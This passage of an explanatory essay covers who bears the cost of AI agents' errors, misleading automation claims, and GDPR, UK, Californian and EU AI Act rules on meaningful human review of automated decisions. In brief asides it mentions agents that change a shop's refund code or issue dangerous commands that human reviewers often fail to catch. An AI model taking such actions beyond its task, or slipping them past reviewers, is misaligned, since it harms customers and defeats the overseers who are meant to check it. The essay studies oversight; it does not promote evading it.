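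A critic can reply that the advertised savings depend on customers not checking most of the work. For the shop, reviewing every refund removed the whole saving.

The critic is right about the savings, but the advertising doesn't contradict the contract, because neither vendor requires its customers to check every routine case. The problem is that a buyer may take "without human assistance" to mean that the work needs no checking, and learn only after a costly error that the buyer was responsible for checking it.

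The conflict is greater for high-stakes work. OpenAI suggests using Presence for insurance claims support and "high-risk internal workflows", and says that the customer company sets the policies. But OpenAI's usage policies prohibit an insurer from letting the agent deny claims without human review. The agent can gather documents and recommend an outcome, as long as a person reviews the high-stakes decisions. This review makes the savings smaller than the advertising suggests, though they may still be large. If an insurer denies 5,000 of its 100,000 claims a year and spends 15 minutes reviewing each denial, the reviews take 1,250 hours, an eighth of the 10,000 staff hours in the earlier example.

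It also makes some sense for the customer to bear most of the losses. The shop decides which tools the agent can use and sets the limits on them. The vendor may not know the shop's refund policy or what the lamp cost. If vendors had to cover every mistaken payment, they would charge more, and careful customers would help pay for careless customers' mistakes.

This argument is weaker when the model misreads a clear receipt, because the vendor can improve the model for all its customers at once, while each customer can only add its own checks. A vendor that doesn't pay for such errors still has a commercial reason to reduce them, since customers can switch to a competitor. But customers who don't measure their agents' error rates may not know that they should switch.

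These documents are standard terms, and large customers may negotiate different ones. Both companies allow signed changes or separate written agreements. A bank that works with OpenAI's engineers on a Presence agent could have an unpublished agreement with a higher liability cap or a promised level of accuracy.

### Risks that vendors do accept

Both companies promise to defend paying customers against claims that the services or their output infringe someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright, and they exempt this protection from the usual liability cap. It has exclusions, for instance when the customer modified the output or knew it was infringing. OpenAI also withdraws its protection for output if the customer ignored or disabled relevant safety features. Vendors are therefore willing to accept large legal risks, but their standard terms don't offer comparable protection against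 a wrong refund or a wrongly denied claim.

OpenAI also promises that its services will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the software skipped the documented pause for approval and sent a refund, the shop might have a valid claim for breach of contract, though the cap would still apply. The promise wouldn't help the shop if the pause worked but an employee approved the wrong amount.

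Some customer service vendors, such as Zendesk and Intercom, tie their fees to results. This gives them a reason to improve their agents, but a company that loses $40 to an agent's mistake saves only the $0.99 fee. The vendor also gets paid for a wrong answer if nobody notices it.

Insurance could cover more of the losses of a company that uses agents, if the policy covers an agent's mistakes and not just system failures or cyberattacks. An insurer would have reason to ask how the company reviews its agents' work and to exclude losses caused by switching off approval steps. But if the company wrongly denied a person's claim, an insurance payout to the company wouldn't help that person unless someone found the error.

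### Automation claims that hid human work

US authorities have acted against companies for misleading claims about automation. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at fast-food drive-throughs. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, although the version Presto built itself needed human help with the vast majority of orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC didn't fine it.

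In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Nate was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on other companies' websites. Prosecutors alleged that Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors while contractors placed the orders by hand, and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

Advertising can therefore understate human involvement as well as overstate it. But the hidden workers in these two cases weren't providing the kind of review a buyer might want. Nate's contractors allegedly did the shopping themselves, so they had little AI work to check. Presto's workers corrected or completed orders, which could have caught errors, but a restaurant that believed the system was fully automated would not have known how much its accuracy depended on them. If the vendor later removed those workers to save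 money, the error rate could rise without any visible change to the product.

In August 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI that it claimed could replace human sales and service staff. The FTC alleged that the company misled small businesses about how much they could earn and failed to honor its refund guarantees.

All three cases are about whether a company made false claims to investors or customers. A vendor that accurately advertises an agent as running without human review would not be making such a claim, even if its customers check nothing.

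## When the law counts human involvement as real

Vendor contracts leave most choices about review to the customer, but for some decisions about people, the law defines what counts as human involvement. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It restricts important decisions that software makes alone, so companies need to know how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside the restriction.

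### What Article 22 covers

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union explains that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess things like someone's finances or reliability. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

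Such a decision is forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. The CJEU calls this a prohibition in principle, so a company can break the rule even if nobody complains. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the outcome. It must also tell people about the automated decision and, on request, give them meaningful information about its logic. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

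A company that can show that a person took part in the decision avoids all these duties, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. This gives companies an incentive to have employees sign decisions with little review. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year. Signing each refusal in 10 seconds would take an employee about 28 hours, while reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours. If a signature alone counted as human involvement, the lender could avoid Article 22 without doing the longer reviews.

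### Why a signature may not count

EU data protection authorities closed this loophole in 2018 by adopting guidelines that require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a similar view while the GDPR still applied there. According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers also had to be confident that nobody would penalize them for overriding the system.

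ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the most detailed version of the test. The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to alter it,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

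The reviewer should assess every decision, and the company should record how. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. If a lender's staff carefully review 10% of refusals, the other 90% are still solely automated. The same is true of exception-only review, in which staff review only the flagged cases.

The ICO also wants the review to come before the company applies the decision to the person. An audit of finished cases therefore doesn't count as human involvement under this test, even if it finds missed errors. Merely typing in the data doesn't count either, nor does designing the system, because that happens long before there is a particular person to decide about.

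In one of the ICO's examples of real involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The manager can do this properly in a few minutes because the records are easy to understand. Profiling is harder to review because, as the ICO points out, its complexity can make an outcome difficult to explain or challenge.

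### When a score is already the decision

The CJEU case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

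The CJEU concluded that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore plays a determining role and significantly affects the applicant, even though another company sends the refusal.

The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would have the information OQ wanted but no duty under Article 22 to explain it, while the lender, which might have that duty, generally wouldn't have the information. The ruling still allows credit scores if one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU sent the case back to the German court, which had serious doubts about whether the German law on scoring provided one.

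The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so a court with different evidence could reach a different result. Suppose two lenders each refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, but one never opens the files, while the other reads every file and usually finds that it supports the score. The ICO's criteria would distinguish between the two lenders, but under the CJEU's reasoning the score might count as the decision at both, since the outcome nearly always follows it. A better test is how each lender treats applicants whose files contradict their scores, for example because the score includes someone else's debt. The careful lender should approve many of them, while the other will refuse nearly all.

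The judgment could matter for agents that prepare decisions for staff. If an outside company's agent assesses loan applicants and the bank almost always follows its advice, that advice is much like a SCHUFA score. But a vendor that processes personal data only on the bank's instructions has a different legal role from SCHUFA, which was responsible for its own use of the data. If the bank runs the agent itself, the gap that worried the CJEU is smaller, and the main issue is whether the employee who signs the decision really reviews it.

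### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act and hadn't adequately explained their qualifications and level of knowledge. In a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied Article 22 to profiles that included a score for the likelihood of fraud.

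The two courts disagreed about the same review process, which suggests that rulings depend heavily on evidence. A company that says its staff check every case may win or lose based on whether it can show who checked, what they looked at and what they could change.

Uber's later dispute with the Dutch data protection authority is also partly about whether a person was involved. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

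The case covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise fares. The Dutch authority also says that a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivation and says the temporary suspensions were usually brief. It plans to appeal, so the fine isn't final. The fine came six years after the complaint, so even if it stands, it does little to help a driver who lost income in 2020.

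### The UK now allows more automation

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox dates the change to February 5, 2026, and describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

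A UK lender can therefore automate refusals openly in most cases. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data. A health insurer that automates a denial based on someone's medical records needs, for example, their explicit consent, or a contract or law that also meets a public-interest condition.

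The new law should make sham reviews less attractive, because a company can automate most decisions without pretending that someone checked them. Some incentive remains, because a company doesn't have to provide the safeguards for decisions with meaningful human involvement.

The same *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* omits the word "meaningful" from its test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence it. A veto button that nobody ever pressed could therefore count as human involvement, though not under the test for companies as the ICO interprets it.

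The definition could still change. The government can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether particular cases count as having meaningful human involvement. The interpretation the ICO published in March 2026 wasn't final either. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on May 29, that the ICO expected to publish final guidance in the summer, and that a statutory code isn't likely to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account.

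In October 2026, the ICO also asked for evidence on how organizations manage AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organizations to choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to what the agent can do with personal data. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner. These expectations are broader than the rules on automated decisions, since an agent can leak or corrupt personal data without making a decision about anyone.

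### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The article currently makes an exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, but a customer can argue that automation isn't necessary if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would let a company rely on the exception even if an employee could have decided instead.

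Article 22 hasn't changed yet. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree on their own position. Neither that article nor Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions Article 22 among the main changes the governments want, so it's unclear whether they support the Commission's wording.

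### California, Colorado and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Companies that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by January 1, 2027. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no one meets these conditions, the company must generally notify people in advance and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

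Colorado's 2024 AI law was written to let people appeal certain harmful decisions, with human review where technically feasible, so a human reviewer would often see a case only after the decision. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and state leaders then worked on a narrower replacement. A company designing its review process would need to check which text applies.

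The EU AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

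These duties have been postponed until December 2, 2027, for systems used in sensitive areas such as credit and employment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that under the AI Act, a system used in employment may be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision. In that case, an employer gains little by having someone sign off on the system's decisions and still has to provide real oversight.

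### What the tests have in common

The table compares the current texts on five elements of meaningful involvement.

| Element | EU guidelines and rulings on Article 22 | UK, draft ICO guidance | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Required | Required, with discretion | Required | Required |
| Competence | Required, and Uber failed to prove it | Training in the system's logic, limitations and risks | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Training and competence, with awareness of automation bias |
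| Information beyond the score | All relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | Any other relevant information | Must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but review must come before the decision applies | No minimum | "Necessary support", but no minimum |
| Evidence of actual use | Company must be able to demonstrate compliance | Record of how the person was involved | Reviewer must actually analyze the information | Logs that the company keeps for at least six months |

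Time is the weakest element because no text sets a minimum number of minutes for a review. This is understandable, since a late-attendance warning takes less time to check than a mortgage application. But the other requirements set a minimum in practice. A reviewer who has 10 seconds can't read an applicant's bank statements, so a company that requires her to work at that speed will struggle to show that she considered them.

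None of the texts sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A reviewer can have the right training, authority, information and records and still miss half of them.

### Four cases

The table below shows how the laws apply to four decisions, assuming that each law covers the company and the person concerned and that the AI Act's postponed duties have begun.

| Case | Article 22 of the GDPR | UK | California | EU AI Act |
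|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal that an employee signs in seconds | Covered | Covered, but allowed with safeguards | Covered, unless a federal exemption applies | Covered |
| Home insurance claim denied by software, with human review only on appeal | Probably covered | Probably covered, but allowed with safeguards | Not covered | Not covered |
| $40 refund | Usually not covered | Usually not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
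| An agent's change to the shop's refund code | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The lender in the first case can't rely on the signature. It could give the employee the application file and enough time to use it, or it could admit that the refusal is automated. In the UK, it would then have to provide the safeguards. In the EU, it would also need one of the three exceptions, and it may struggle to argue that automation is necessary if its staff already decide similar loans by hand. Many bank loans fall outside California's rules because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

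The second case could be the stolen bicycle, if the insurer's software denies the $500 claim and a person reviews it only when the customer appeals. The ICO gives a similar example, in which a bank's system sets credit limits and nobody reviews a limit unless the customer challenges it. The ICO concludes that there is no meaningful human involvement. Human review on appeal is one of the safeguards for an automated decision, but it doesn't make the original decision any less automated. If 5% of customers appeal, as Cigna expected for its denials, a person will check only one denial in 20.

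The insurer could argue that the law doesn't apply because $500 isn't significant. The ICO lists denial of insurance among the effects to consider, but whether the effect is significant may depend on the customer. Someone who needs the bicycle to get to work loses more than someone who has two others. When a company can't reliably tell which customers a decision will affect seriously, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to all of them.

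The second argument is that the software made no decision. According to the ICO, a system doesn't make a decision when it automatically applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. An insurer could argue this about a rule against paying for thefts that happened before the policy began, and could argue much the same under Anthropic's usage policy. The argument is stronger when the date comes from a form than when an AI model has to interpret conflicting documents to establish it.

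Neither California's list of significant decisions nor the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes this kind of claim, though the AI Act does cover pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance. The US state laws that require a clinician to decide denials wouldn't apply either, since they concern health insurance.

Granting or refusing a $40 refund normally doesn't have a significant effect on the customer. She may still have a right to the money under consumer law, and the shop may be liable for what its agent told her, as Air Canada was. But the shop can choose how much human review to provide. This changes if the agent does more than settle one request. National Law Review includes fraud detection and the refusal of returns or payment options among the uses a business may need to check. An agent that labels a customer a fraudster and bars her from all future purchases on credit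 could harm her far more than one that refuses a single refund.

The code change falls outside all four laws because it isn't a decision about a person, even if it affects every refund the shop makes. If the agent instead changed a lender's credit-scoring software, the laws would cover the resulting loan decisions. A developer's careful review of the code still wouldn't count as human involvement in those decisions, because the ICO doesn't count designing or building a system. General data security duties would apply if the change exposed customers' data, but they don't require a person to read every line.

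These laws therefore let companies decide how much human review most of their agents' work gets. This makes some sense for small refunds, where review costs more than it saves. But whether the laws apply depends on the effect on each individual, so they can fail to cover an error that costs 100,000 customers $5 each.

### Whether these duties improve decisions

Ben Green argues in "The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms" (2022) that these requirements can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies and identified two flaws. First, people often can't do what the policies expect, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their corrections can introduce new errors. Second, relying on oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agencies and vendors behind it shift the blame to the person who signed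 off.

An invented example shows how a weak review could be worse than none. A lender's software wrongly refuses 500 applicants a year.

| Arrangement | What happens | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Employee signs in seconds, and the lender claims real involvement | She catches 2%, and applicants aren't offered a way to contest | 490 |
| Lender admits the decision is automated and offers the safeguards | 10% of those wrongly refused contest, and staff correct 60% of these cases | 470 |
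| Employee reviews each file properly | She catches 40% | 300 |

The signature costs money, and it leaves more errors than openly automating the decision because applicants lose the chance to contest it. It shouldn't legally count as human involvement, but the lender may get away with it if nobody investigates. The third row supports the opposite view, since a duty that produced proper reviews would prevent far more errors than appeals do. The dispute is mostly over which of these arrangements the duties produce in practice.

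Some evidence supports Green's position. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes that companies implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. People who review agents' work also often have low measured catch rates, even when they have the authority to reject it. Green studied government policies, but commercial reviewers face the same difficulties, often with more pressure to save time.

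Defenders of the duties can answer that a token review breaks the rules as regulators and the Amsterdam court interpret them, so the problem is weak enforcement. The duties also give drivers and borrowers something specific to demand in court. Without those duties, Uber wouldn't have had to explain what its reviewers did. This is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't show that an average reviewer catches many errors, because courts hear only the few cases that someone brings.

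A more promising reply is to require institutions to test their reviewers. Green makes a similar proposal, in which an agency would first justify using an algorithm at all, then provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and finally submit both to public review before adopting the system. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person was present. They also distinguish people who check individual outputs from those who watch for patterns across many cases and those who enforce the rules. A company could have the people who watch for patterns test the reviewers, so that reviewers don't assess themselves.

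A regulator could make this measurable by requiring lenders, for example, to show with 95% confidence that their reviewers catch more than 30% of planted errors. In a test with 100 planted errors, the reviewers would have to catch at least 39. A team that matched the 39% catch rate of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* would pass only about half the time, and one that performed like Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would almost certainly fail. A lender that failed would have to improve its review or treat its decisions as automated and provide the safeguards.

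A lender can add another person's debt to a test file and see whether the reviewer notices. It can't as easily plant a wrong judgment about whether an applicant would have repaid, because nobody knows the right answer for someone who never got the loan. Testing would therefore show whether reviewers catch factual mistakes, but not whether the lender's criteria are fair, so Green's demand that an institution first justify using the algorithm still matters, however good its reviewers are.
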